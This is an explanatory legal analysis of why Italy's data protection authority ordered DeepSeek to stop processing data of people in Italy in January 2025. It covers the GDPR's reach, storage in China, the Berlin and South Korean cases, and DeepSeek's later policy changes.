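# Why Italy's Garante blocked DeepSeek in January 2025 and how DeepSeek responded

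## From the first questions to the order, 28 to 30 January 2025

On 30 January 2025 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, ordered two Chinese companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through their chatbot, DeepSeek. The Garante had sent the companies its first questions two days earlier. They had replied that they were not in the Italian market and that European data protection law did not apply to them.

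The law in question, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has governed the processing of personal data across the European Union since 2018. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and processing covers almost anything a company can do with it, from collecting and storing it to training an AI model on it. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal basis for each use (such as consent or the performance of a contract), must tell people what it does with their data, and must keep the data secure. The GDPR can also apply to a company outside the Union if it offers goods or services to people inside.

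Every member state has at least one supervisory authority to enforce these rules. Article 2-bis of the Italian Privacy Code gives the Garante that role in Italy. The AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, also has the word "Garante" in its full Italian name, but it is a separate body. The AGCM later opened its own case about DeepSeek.

DeepSeek is a startup from Hangzhou. Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and its subsidiary, Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, run the chatbot. According to the AGCM (2025), which relied on the companies' filing, people in Italy could use the web version from 2 November 2023, and the app launched worldwide on 15 January 2025. Its popularity surged later that month with R1, a model that DeepSeek presented as the equal of OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that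 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in market value on 27 January. By then the app had an estimated 2.6 million downloads and led the Apple and Google charts, according to Euroconsumers' *The full story of DeepSeek* (2025).

The Garante had temporarily blocked another chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, in March 2023. Italy was the first Western country to do so, according to AFP's *Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2025). OpenAI closed the service to users in Italy and immediately told the Garante that it would cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Twelve days after the order, the Garante suspended the ban and gave OpenAI a list of measures to carry out.

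### The consumer groups' report and the Garante's questions

On 28 January the Italian consumer association Altroconsumo and Euroconsumers, the international group it belongs to, sent the Garante a legal report on DeepSeek's privacy policy, Euroconsumers' *Notification pursuant to Article 144 of the Code* (2025). It was technically a *segnalazione*, a report that anyone may send to the Garante whether or not their own data are at stake, though press accounts tend to call it a complaint.

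The groups objected that DeepSeek stored data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and that the policy gave no clear legal basis for processing. They also said DeepSeek gave too little information about profiling, age checks, how long it kept data and how users could exercise their rights. They asked the Garante to urgently impose a temporary restriction on processing Italian users' data, and to issue warnings or reprimands.

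The groups also argued that the Garante was the right authority to act. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with its main or only EU establishment in one member state answers chiefly to that state's authority for cross-border processing. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so the groups reasoned that each national authority could act on its own territory. As precedent, they cited the Garante's decision of 2 November 2024, which fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT.

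In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, overturned that precedent. It held the fine unlawful because OpenAI had acquired a recognised Irish establishment before the Garante reached its final decision, so the case should have moved to the Irish authority. The ruling does little to weaken the argument about DeepSeek, because the court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings while OpenAI still lacked a recognised EU establishment, and DeepSeek told the AGCM that it had no offices outside China.

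The Garante sent its request for information the same day. Euronews (2025) reported that the consumer groups' letter had triggered it. That is possible, but the timing is tight. The electronic stamp on the report corresponds to 15:33 in Rome, and the Garante announced its request late that Tuesday. This left only a few hours to read a legal report and draft questions, so the Garante may well have been preparing its request already. It mentioned neither group in its press releases or in the order.

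According to its press release of 28 January, *IA* (2025), the Garante asked the two companies and their affiliates which personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what kind of information they used to train the AI system. If they had gathered personal data by web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, they had to explain how they informed both registered users and people who had never signed up. The second group matters because scraping can collect data about people who have never heard of DeepSeek and have no account through which the company could notify them.

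The Garante justified the request by citing a possible high risk to the data of "millions of people in Italy", but did not say how many Italian users DeepSeek had. It gave the company 20 days to answer, until 17 February. The GDPR already requires controllers to tell people most of what the Garante asked about and to keep written records of their processing, so a company that had prepared for the European market would have had much of the answer on file.

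### The app disappears and the companies reply

By Wednesday 29 January, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy. Apple's store showed a notice that it was "currently not available in the country or area you are in" (Bernabei and Jones, 2025, *DeepSeek app unavailable in Apple and Google app stores in Italy*, Reuters). Reuters' *DeepSeek cannot be accessed on Apple and Google app stores in Italy* reported that Google's store showed a message that the download was not supported in Italy, and that the cause was not immediately clear. ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025), published that afternoon, quoted the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, as saying he did not know whether the disappearance "was down to us or not".

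The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), briefly summarises the companies' reply. They said they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that they had removed the DeepSeek app from the Italian app stores. They also maintained that the GDPR did not apply to their processing of personal data.

Many reports nevertheless credit Italy with the removal. Xinhua's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025) does so, and Euroconsumers wrote that the app "was blocked" soon after the request for information. The dates show that no formal measure caused the removal. On 29 January the Garante had only asked questions. It issued its order a day later, when the app was already gone, and addressed it to the two companies, with no instruction to Apple or Google. Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025) gives the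 correct sequence, with the app unavailable on Wednesday and the block on Thursday.

DeepSeek gave the AGCM the same account in September 2025 and described the withdrawal as voluntary. The AGCM's decision dates the withdrawal to "after 29 January", although reporters found the app already missing from the stores that day. The withdrawal was voluntary in that no order compelled it. But the app disappeared less than 24 hours after the Garante announced its request, and Xinhua noted media reports that people in other European states could still download it. The companies most likely pulled the app because the Garante had started asking questions, perhaps hoping this would end the matter.

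The companies' claim to have withdrawn the app from Italy is hard to reconcile with their claim never to have entered that market. They may have meant that they had never aimed the service at Italy. They later told the AGCM that they had run no advertising there beyond posting news on their official channels on X, Discord and LinkedIn. Whether that would take them outside the GDPR depends on the law's territorial scope. The Garante found that their reply to its questions had failed to clarify the main aspects of the processing.

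Guido Scorza, one of the four members of the Garante's board, later recalled in Italpress' *DeepSeek, Scorza (Garante Privacy) “Regole valgono per tutti i Paesi”* that the companies had 20 days to answer and simply replied that they did not plan to be in Italy and did not recognise the Garante's jurisdiction. Since they were still providing the service, he saw no option but to order them to stop. OpenAI's offer to cooperate in 2023 had given the Garante something to negotiate over, but the companies' denial of its jurisdiction left it much less room.

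The Garante's order dates the companies' reply to 29 January and cites a registration number. *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante's press release of 30 January, describes their communication as "received today". The Garante has not explained the difference, but a message that arrived late on the 29th and reached the board the next morning would account for both dates. The difference matters little, because on either date the companies had used at most two of their 20 days and the Garante decided within about a day of hearing from them.

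### The checks and the order of 30 January

Before deciding, the Garante checked the companies' claim that they were not present in Italy. It confirmed that Apple and Google no longer offered the app, and that the QR code on DeepSeek's website, which led to their stores, no longer gave access to it. But the website still worked, and people who already had an account could log in as usual. New users might have trouble registering, but a notice on the site attributed this to "large-scale malicious attacks" on the service, not to any effort to keep Italians out, and asked them to try again. The Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered DeepSeek to people in Italy and processed their data.

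The board then adopted order number 33 of 2025. The order declared the processing unlawful, citing several GDPR breaches, including in the privacy policy and the storage of data in China. It imposed a "definitive limitation" on the DeepSeek service's processing of personal data of people in Italy. The limitation applies based on a person's location, so it covers a German tourist in Rome but not an Italian living in Berlin. The order took effect as soon as the companies received it. The Garante opened an investigation at the same time.

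The "limitation" on processing the data of people in Italy amounted to an order to stop serving them, because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user has typed, or keep an account open without storing the user's details. The order was addressed to the companies and relied on them to comply. The Garante did not tell internet providers to cut off the website, which remained reachable, although headlines such as the Associated Press' *Italy blocks access to the Chinese AI application DeepSeek* (2025) suggest a technical barrier.

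The Garante called the measure "definitive" even though it also called it urgent and "pending the completion of the necessary investigation". The term comes from Article 58(2)(f) GDPR, which lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" and was also the basis for the order of the Garante (2023) against ChatGPT. A definitive limitation has no set end date and stays in place until the Garante lifts or changes it, or a court overturns it. The investigation could still settle everything else, such as fines or further corrective measures, and the Garante expressly reserved those decisions. In *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, D'Ottavio reads the ban as lasting until the companies have clarified and fixed the problems under investigation. That fits Scorza's remark that the Garante would step back if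 DeepSeek really turned out not to be operating in Italy. A year later, Christakis and Raj found the ban still in force.

The Garante had handled the ChatGPT case differently. Its 2023 limitation was provisional. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the president adopted it alone under an urgency procedure and the board ratified it afterwards. The fine came after a formal notice in January 2024, written defences in March, a hearing in April and a decision in November. With DeepSeek, the full board declared the processing unlawful two days after the Garante's first letter. The haste led to at least one error in the order, which dates DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025 (presumably 2024), more than ten months in the future.

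A controller that breaches the order may commit a crime under Article 170 of the Privacy Code. It also risks an administrative fine under Article 83(5)(e) GDPR of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Tribunale di Roma, the Garante had already used Article 83(5)(e) against OpenAI, which it accused of failing to run an information campaign it had ordered in 2023. That charge was later overturned along with the rest of the fine.

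The companies could challenge the order before an ordinary court within 30 days of being notified of it, or within 60 days if the applicant lived abroad. The longer period would have applied to DeepSeek. If the companies were notified on the day the Garante issued the order, the deadline was 31 March 2025.

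## The legal grounds: whether European law applied, and data stored in China

The companies' claim that the GDPR did not apply to them would, if correct, have undermined the whole order. A company outside the GDPR does not have to give its users a privacy notice, appoint an EU representative or answer the Garante's questions. The Garante therefore had to decide whether the GDPR applied before it could find any breach.

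### Whether the GDPR applied

Article 3 of the GDPR covers companies with an establishment in the Union, such as a branch or subsidiary, wherever they process the data. DeepSeek had none, but Article 3(2) also covers companies that process the data of people in the Union in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there. The Garante relied on the offer of services, under Article 3(2)(a), which applies even when the service is free, as DeepSeek's chatbot was.

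It is difficult to determine what counts as an offer. Under Recital 23, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, it must be apparent that the company "envisages" offering services to people in at least one member state. A website that people there can open is not enough to show this. Better evidence would be that customers can order in a member state's language or pay in its currency, or that the company mentions customers in the Union.

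The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the Union's national authorities, including the Garante. In one example from the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a woman in Italy books a room in New York through the hotel's own website. The hotel does not target or monitor people in Europe, so the GDPR does not apply, even though it collected data from someone in Italy.

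DeepSeek's best argument is that it was in the same position as the hotel, because it ran a website that people almost anywhere could open. It had not held a launch in Italy, had no privacy policy in Italian, and withdrew the app from Italy as soon as the Garante asked about it. The Garante reported only the companies' conclusion that the GDPR did not apply, so it is unclear whether they made this argument.

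Because the website and existing accounts still worked in Italy on 30 January, the Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service there. That is a strong word for the evidence, since a working website is not enough under Recital 23. The existing accounts show that DeepSeek was still serving people in Italy, but the New York hotel has Italian customers too. The Garante did not discuss Recital 23 or record anything about marketing, the number of Italian users or whether people could use the chatbot in Italian.

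The companies gave better evidence in their own reply when they said they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, since it must have been there before. Developers choose the countries in which Apple and Google offer their apps, and DeepSeek had just shown that it could withdraw from Italy alone. Putting an app in the Italian stores goes well beyond running a website that Italians happen to find. Withdrawing the app later doesn't change this, because the question is whether DeepSeek was offering the service when it collected the data.

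The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) gave fuller reasons when it took up the same question five months later. It noted that both app stores described the app in German and that people could use the service in German. The store descriptions are the stronger evidence, since a language model can learn German from its training data without anyone planning to enter the German market. Similar facts about Italian would have made the Garante's case much stronger.

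The companies' blanket denial is also hard to reconcile with how the GDPR works. According to the EDPB, the law can apply to some of a company's processing operations and not others, so each has to be assessed separately. The GDPR could cover DeepSeek's handling of a chat from Milan but not one from Shanghai.

The Garante was probably right that the GDPR applied, but its stated reasons do not prove it. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that every data protection authority that considered DeepSeek's claim that the GDPR did not apply rejected it. But those authorities were deciding the reach of their own powers, and a court might have asked for more evidence.

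### The breaches the Garante found

The Garante then set out six groups of breaches, most of them in a single sentence.

| Provision | What it requires | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Cooperation with the authority on request | The companies' reply did not clarify the main aspects of the processing |
| Articles 12 to 14 | Clear information for people about the use of their data | The privacy policy was only in English and did not fully meet the information duties |
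| Article 6 | A legal basis for each use of personal data | The policy did not give a precise legal basis for each processing activity |
| Chapter III | Rights such as access, correction and erasure | The lack of information affected people's ability to exercise their rights |
| Article 32 | Security appropriate to the risk | According to the policy, DeepSeek stored the data in China |
| Article 27 | A representative in the Union, appointed in writing | The companies had not appointed one |

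The missing representative is the most straightforward of these, provided that the GDPR applied. A representative gives authorities and users a contact in the Union. A few days after the Italian order, Luxembourg's authority warned that without one, people would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights, as quoted by Christakis and Raj. DeepSeek appointed a representative in May 2025. Doing so earlier would not have taken the case away from the Garante, because a representative does not count as an establishment.

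Four of the six findings rest on the privacy policy, which the Garante misdated. Christakis and Raj confirm that it was from December 2024. Article 12 requires information to be "intelligible" but does not expressly require a translation. Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, argues that users can give valid consent only if they understand the policy, so a service provided in Italy needs one in Italian. That is reasonable if DeepSeek was offering its service to Italians, but much less so if they had merely come across it. The Garante's brief treatment of Article 3 therefore weakens the finding about the policy's language too.

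The Article 6 finding also relies on an inference that may not hold. Article 6 requires a company to have a legal basis, while Article 13 requires it to tell users what that basis is. A company that leaves the legal basis out of its policy breaches Article 13, but it may still have one. In the Garante's favour, controllers are expected under the GDPR to be able to demonstrate compliance, and the companies had not answered when the Garante asked them directly for their legal bases.

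The finding on rights follows from the same gap. As Romano explains, people who do not know the legal basis cannot tell which rights they have. For example, a user can withdraw consent only if the company relies on consent. The Garante did not cite any user whose request DeepSeek had refused, so its finding was that the policy made rights difficult to exercise.

The Garante found a breach of Article 31, the duty to cooperate, after one day, although the companies still had more than two weeks to answer. This would have been harsh if they had asked for more time, but they had denied that the law applied to them, which gave the Garante little reason to expect a fuller answer later.

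### When data sent to China count as a "transfer"

The Garante treated storage in China as a breach of Article 32, the GDPR's rule on security. It did not cite Chapter V, which governs transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. Under Chapter V, a company can transfer data if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately (Article 45). Otherwise the company needs safeguards such as standard contractual clauses (Article 46) or an exception for specific situations (Article 49). The Commission has made no adequacy decision for China.

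It is tempting to conclude that DeepSeek broke the transfer rules too. Romano notes that the Garante expressed no specific opinion on the matter, but goes on to apply Articles 45 and 46 to the case. Whether they apply depends on what a transfer is, and the GDPR does not define the term. The EDPB guidelines fill the gap with a test in three parts, all of which must hold:

1. A controller or processor (the "exporter") is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question. A processor is a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, such as a cloud host.
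2. The exporter sends the data, or otherwise makes them available, to another controller, joint controller or processor (the "importer").
3. The importer is in a country outside the European Economic Area, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

Suppose a user in Rome types a question into DeepSeek, and it goes straight to the company in Hangzhou. Even if the GDPR applies to DeepSeek, Chapter V does not apply here, because it covers only transfers. A transfer requires a controller or processor to export the data. The user is not a controller or processor of their own data, and DeepSeek collects the question directly from the user.

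The EDPB gives a nearly identical example. Maria orders a dress for delivery to her home in Rome and types her name and address into the seller's website. The seller has no presence in the Union but targets the European market. According to the EDPB, this "does not constitute a transfer of personal data", although the seller must follow the rest of the GDPR. The rule makes practical sense because standard contractual clauses are a contract between the company that sends the data and the one that receives them, but here no company sends the data, so there is no one to sign as the sender.

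If DeepSeek passes the Roman user's question to a separate Chinese company that provides it with cloud or security services, DeepSeek is an exporter subject to the GDPR and the other company is an importer in China. This is a transfer, even though both companies are Chinese. The EDPB reaches the same result when Maria's clothing seller hires a processor outside Europe, and it expressly says that Chapter V covers transfers within "the same" third country.

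DeepSeek may well have made transfers of this kind. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company, although that investigation concerned Korean users. Sharing between Hangzhou DeepSeek and Beijing DeepSeek might also count, because the EDPB accepts that companies in one group can be separate controllers or processors. The Garante named both companies as controllers but did not say how data moved between them.

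DeepSeek's later wording leaves both possibilities open. Christakis quotes the 14 February 2025 version of the policy, which told European users that storage in China "may be a direct provision of your personal data to us or a transfer". Christakis is probably mistaken in describing the December 2024 version as silent on where DeepSeek stored data. The Garante cited the policy as its source for storage in China, D'Ottavio writes that the policy expressly informed users of this, and Christakis's own study with Raj describes the disclosure as candid.

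### Whether the Garante showed that storage in China was insecure

A company that collects data directly still has to consider where it stores the data. The EDPB tells controllers to consider conflicting foreign laws and excessive government access when choosing security measures under Article 32. A controller might need extensive protections, or might conclude that it cannot lawfully process the data in that country at all. The Garante's use of Article 32 fits this guidance, and Christakis and Raj praise it as more precise than the approach in Berlin.

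But the Garante also had more to prove under Article 32. To find a breach of Chapter V, an authority has to show that a company transferred data without a valid safeguard or exception. Under Article 32, it has to show that the security was inadequate for the risk, which means describing the risk and what the company did to reduce it. The Garante did not name a Chinese law or explain how the state might obtain users' chats, and it did not discuss encryption or access controls. It inferred a breach of Article 32 directly from the data being stored in China. The EDPB's guidance does not support a rule that storage in a particular country is always insecure.

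The Garante could reply that the companies had told it nothing about their security and that it was acting urgently, with an investigation still to come. That would explain a provisional finding, but the Garante declared an actual breach. The choice of article also affects the maximum fine, which for a breach of Article 32 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is half the maximum for an unlawful transfer.

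One of the Garante's four board members gave a reason outside the order, saying in an interview quoted by D'Ottavio that data protection was "subordinated to state control in China". Chinese law offers some support for this. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to cooperate with the government, according to JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek*. JURIST adds that there is no documented case of the government forcing a company to hand over user data. This is only slightly reassuring, since such demands would be unlikely to become public.

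China also has a general data protection law, the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. But according to Romano, cooperation with the state can override the law's consent rules, and the government retains powers to access data that companies hold. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection also pointed out that DeepSeek users in China lack the enforceable rights and effective legal remedies that EU law guarantees. If a Chinese authority obtained the chats of a user in Rome from DeepSeek, that disclosure would itself be a transfer under the EDPB's test, because a public authority can be an importer.

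The Garante could have based a reasoned Article 32 finding on this material, because the state's legal powers were a specific risk it could assess. It would still have needed to consider what protection DeepSeek had in place.

DeepSeek also had a security failure that had little to do with Chinese law. Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's review of the case, describes a DeepSeek database that researchers found exposed "within minutes". It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, and an attacker could have taken full control of it. Christakis attributes the discovery to Wiz Research and dates it to January 2025. The Garante did not mention the exposed database, although it would have been a much simpler basis for an Article 32 finding.

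### Berlin's case under the transfer rules

The Berlin authority relied on Chapter V instead. On 6 May 2025 it asked Hangzhou DeepSeek to remove its apps from German app stores, stop the transfers to China or meet the legal requirements for them. The company did not comply, and on 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection announced that DeepSeek was violating Article 46(1). The commissioner said that DeepSeek transferred users' data to "Chinese data processors" and stored them in China, that the EU had no adequacy decision for China, and that the company had not provided convincing evidence of equivalent protection.

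The Berlin authority then reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal. Berlin coordinated the report with the authorities of three other German states. Apple and Google had to review the notices promptly, but they did not have to remove the app.

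Christakis criticised both steps in an article for the European Law Blog. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary, the article considers the Chapter V claim "on thin ice" because collecting data directly from users is not a transfer under the EDPB's guidelines. Christakis also considered the notices the wrong tool, since they are not binding and only make the platform aware of an allegation. Christakis was concerned that private companies would end up judging complex data protection disputes, and that an app might be treated as illegal in one member state but acceptable in another.

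The criticism of the transfer claim is right about data that users send straight to DeepSeek, as Maria's order shows. But Berlin also alleged that DeepSeek passes data on to separate processors. The criticism is less convincing there, because those disclosures would be transfers and would need safeguards under Article 46. Berlin's announcement did not name the processors or explain what they did, so it is hard to tell how much of its case they could support. Christakis also allows that transfers may occur, and faults DeepSeek for not setting out additional protections "to the extent that Chapter V transfers do take place".

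Christakis writes that both platforms declined Berlin's request to remove the app, and Christakis and Raj found in January 2026 that it was still available in both German stores.

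## What the order changed, and what DeepSeek did next

The order of 30 January 2025 changed very little for people in Italy who wanted to use DeepSeek. The app was already gone from the app stores, people who had installed it could still use it, and the website stayed open. Longo described the same situation at least a month later in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, an article for the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, and remarked that the word "blocks" in the Garante's January press release now sounded optimistic.

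The order bound only the two companies, and they did not close the service to Italy. According to the Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), they complied "partially" by removing the app, and maintained that blocking access from Italy was technically impossible. But the Garante had recorded in the order that the app was already gone, so the removal cannot have been a response to the order, although keeping the app out of the stores afterwards might count as one. An imperfect block is also possible, because a website can refuse connections from Italian internet addresses, although some people would get around this with a VPN, which hides a user's location. OpenAI had closed ChatGPT to users in Italy in 2023.

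Even delivering the order was difficult. The Garante turned to the Italian embassy in Beijing, which passed the order to the Chinese foreign ministry but warned that it could not guarantee that the Chinese authorities would forward it, return proof of delivery or reply. The Garante concluded that the companies had received the order because they later communicated with the regulator about its contents. That conclusion is reasonable, but the date of receipt remains unclear, and the deadline for an appeal was probably later than 31 March 2025.

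There is no sign that the Garante has used the penalties for disobeying the order. According to its press summary, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), it reported 65 suspected crimes to the judicial authorities in 2025, 54 of which concerned the sharing of sexual images without consent. The other offences it listed were the remote monitoring of workers, unauthorised access to computer systems and false statements to the Garante.

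### Why internet providers did not block the website

Longo reports that the Garante also wrote to AIIP, an association of Italian internet providers, to point out that DeepSeek was breaking the law. The Garante did not ask the providers to block the site, because no Italian law gave it a basis for doing so. AIIP said it was open to discussion but would not block anything without a legal obligation. A block by its members would have had a limited effect anyway, since the association does not include the biggest providers, such as TIM, WindTre and Fastweb.

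Italian law requires internet providers to block access to pirated football and illegal betting, but it has no equivalent rule for services that breach privacy law. AGCOM, Italy's communications authority, can also have illegal football streams cut off in real time. The operator of a pirate stream may be just as hard to reach as a company in Hangzhou, but the stream can still be blocked because the duty falls on providers in Italy.

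The Garante told Il Sole 24 Ore that without a way to block illegal services it "becomes impossible to enforce our measures". The DeepSeek case supports this, but it also shows why Parliament might hesitate to grant that power. Blocking a chatbot cuts off much lawful use, and the Garante had declared DeepSeek's processing unlawful after two days, with thin reasoning on whether the GDPR applied.

The Garante also asked for help from AGCOM, which enforces the Digital Services Act in Italy. Longo doubted this would be enough, because the act does not deal explicitly with privacy, and thought a block would probably need a specific law. The Garante was reportedly considering referring the matter to Parliament.

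The law does not appear to have changed since, and the Garante mentions no new blocking power in its annual report's account of the DeepSeek case. It had an obvious chance to raise the problem on 7 May 2025, when it gave evidence on the government's AI bill to two committees of the Chamber of Deputies. In October 2025 it acted against Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images, and again it could only direct its order at the operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands. The EDPB's task force on generative AI has looked at how the GDPR and the Digital Services Act might be used together in such cases. The Berlin authority had already tried that in June 2025, when it reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google without success.

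### What DeepSeek changed in Europe

DeepSeek kept its website accessible in Italy but began adapting its documents to European data protection law, which it had said did not apply to it. On 14 February 2025, two weeks after the order, it issued a new privacy policy with a supplement for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The Greek data protection authority opened an investigation on 6 February, after a request from the civil society group Homo Digitalis. Christakis and Raj report that the authority issued an interim ruling on 21 May, and that a week later DeepSeek told the authority it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna, as its EU representative. The authority closed that part of its investigation the following day. Under Article 27, only a company subject to the GDPR needs a representative, so the appointment is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's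 position in January. DeepSeek had started to act as if the GDPR applied, though it could say it was just being cautious.

DeepSeek updated the policy again on 22 December 2025. The table compares these changes with the Garante's objections.

| Garante's objection | What DeepSeek did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to cooperate (Article 31) | Dealt with the Garante after the order | The website stayed open to Italy |
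| Incomplete privacy information, only in English (Articles 12 to 14) | Added a European supplement | Little detail on data from the web; Christakis and Raj mention no Italian version |
| No precise legal bases (Article 6) | Matched its purposes to legal bases in a table | Whether the stated basis can justify training AI models |
| Rights hard to exercise (Chapter III) | Listed users' rights and gave a European contact | No clear way for Europeans to refuse the use of their chats for training |
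| Storage in China (Article 32) | Stated openly that it stores data in China | The data are still in China |
| No EU representative (Article 27) | Appointed Prighter in May 2025 | Nothing, apart from the delay |

The changes address much of the Garante's complaint about information, but not its objection to storage under Article 32. The Garante already knew from the old policy that the data were stored in China, and telling users this more clearly does not make the data safer. To answer the objection, DeepSeek would have to show how the data are protected there or move them elsewhere.

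The other large gap in the policy concerns training. DeepSeek's main legal basis for this is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use personal data without consent unless people's interests and rights outweigh its reasons for doing so. According to Christakis and Raj, the policy discloses that DeepSeek trains its models on personal data, including some from public online sources, but does not explain how DeepSeek collects the online data, which sources it uses or how it filters out sensitive details. The Garante had asked about web scraping in its first letter.

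The policy mentions a general right to object, but users must make a request, which the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. An opt-out setting is much simpler. DeepSeek's policy falls short of the standard the Garante applied to a US social network that planned to train AI on its European users' data from November 2025, also on the basis of legitimate interests. In that case, the Garante checked that users had a switch to refuse and that people without an account had a form to do so.

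### Why DeepSeek did more in South Korea

DeepSeek had already built a training opt-out for South Korea by 17 March 2025. The Korean case began much like the Italian one. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent its first questions on 31 January. DeepSeek had no local representative and no privacy policy in Korean. But it acknowledged that it had partly neglected Korean law when it launched worldwide, and it appointed a local representative.

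On 15 February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the PIPC's request. People who already had the app could still use it, so the immediate effect was similar to Italy's. The two cases began to differ in the following weeks, while the PIPC inspected the service.

The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without obtaining their consent or disclosing the transfers. The data included the full text of prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it needed the company's services for security and to improve the user interface. The PIPC considered sending the prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped new transfers on 10 April. DeepSeek also introduced age checks and a Korean privacy policy, and revised a passage about collecting "keystroke patterns", which it said it had never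 done.

The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the data it had transferred, strengthen security and keep its Korean policy available. DeepSeek accepted on 28 April and returned to the app stores that day, just over ten weeks after the suspension. The recommendations then became binding. DeepSeek had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the PIPC planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

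Christakis and Raj call this pattern "selective engagement" and offer several explanations. One is that DeepSeek had reason to fear ignoring the PIPC, which had a record of tough enforcement. But the Garante had a similar record. It had blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and, less than three months before the DeepSeek order, fined OpenAI €15 million. Neither regulator had a local DeepSeek office to pursue when it sent its first questions. Christakis and Raj also point to the ways Korea could hold the company to account, such as the local representative and the inspections, though these were partly a result of DeepSeek's cooperation.

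Their argument about markets is more convincing, with some adjustment. DeepSeek could do without Italy, as its downloads grew by 960% worldwide in the nine months after R1's release and its largest market shares were in countries such as China, Belarus and Russia. But this doesn't explain why it made an effort in South Korea, where its market share was not among the largest. The benefit of complying may matter more. In South Korea, satisfying one regulator reopened the app stores for the whole country. In Italy, it would have brought back the app in one EU member state, where the website worked anyway, and authorities in about a dozen other European countries could still have pursued their own concerns.

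Christakis and Raj also suggest, more generously, that a small company under pressure from so many regulators had to prioritize. That could explain slow progress in Europe, but not why the companies so quickly denied that European law applied, when asking the Garante for more time would have been easier.

DeepSeek's conduct also seems to have depended on what each authority wanted from it. The PIPC set out specific changes and offered DeepSeek a way to return. The Greek authority pressed it to appoint a representative, which costs little, and DeepSeek did so within a week of the ruling. DeepSeek also offered commitments to the AGCM in September 2025. The Garante's order, by contrast, contained no list of measures like the one OpenAI received in 2023, so DeepSeek had no specific changes it could make to end the ban.

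DeepSeek met none of the terms that Berlin's data protection authority set in May 2025 over transfers to China, which suggests that a clear demand is not enough if complying is burdensome. So far the company has changed its policies and settings, appointed representatives and, in South Korea, stopped sending prompts to another company, but it has not moved its European users' data out of China.

### Whether the order still stands

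The order is most likely still in force in late 2026, but no Garante document confirms whether it is. Christakis and Raj wrote on 29 January 2026 that the ban remained in place. But ECC-Net Italia, the Italian office of the European Consumer Centres Network, said in a June 2025 news item, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the service was "only reinstated after DeepSeek implemented corrective measures" and made commitments on data protection.

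ECC-Net Italia gave no date for this and cited no decision. The Garante's annual report, presented on 2 July 2026, contradicts the claim. It describes partial compliance and a continuing dispute over access from Italy, and mentions no reinstatement. ECC-Net Italia may have confused DeepSeek with ChatGPT, which returned to Italy in 2023 after OpenAI agreed to make changes. The annual report covers 2025, so it might not include a decision from 2026. But a definitive limitation does not expire by itself, and there is no sign that the Garante or a court has ended this one.

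The investigation also appears to be open. The Garante reports that the Greek, Austrian and French authorities have opened inquiries into the same companies, and that discussions continue in the EDPB's task force. By December 2026 the Garante had been investigating DeepSeek for about 22 months, which would not be unusual. It provisionally restricted a US company's companion chatbot in February 2023 and did not conclude that case until April 2025, more than two years later.

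The Garante has not announced a fine against DeepSeek. It could still impose one for past breaches that DeepSeek has since corrected, as a case from July 2026 shows. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the Garante fined Character Technologies, the US company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. The Garante found, among other things, that the company had appointed its EU representative late, as DeepSeek also did.

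DeepSeek does not seem to have appealed either. In its annual report, the Garante notes that the maker of the companion chatbot challenged its decision in court, but it mentions no challenge from DeepSeek.

### Whether the OpenAI judgment could help DeepSeek

In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine, but the judgment is of little help to DeepSeek as things stand. The court found that the OpenAI case should have moved to Ireland, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which only a final decision fixes which authority is competent.

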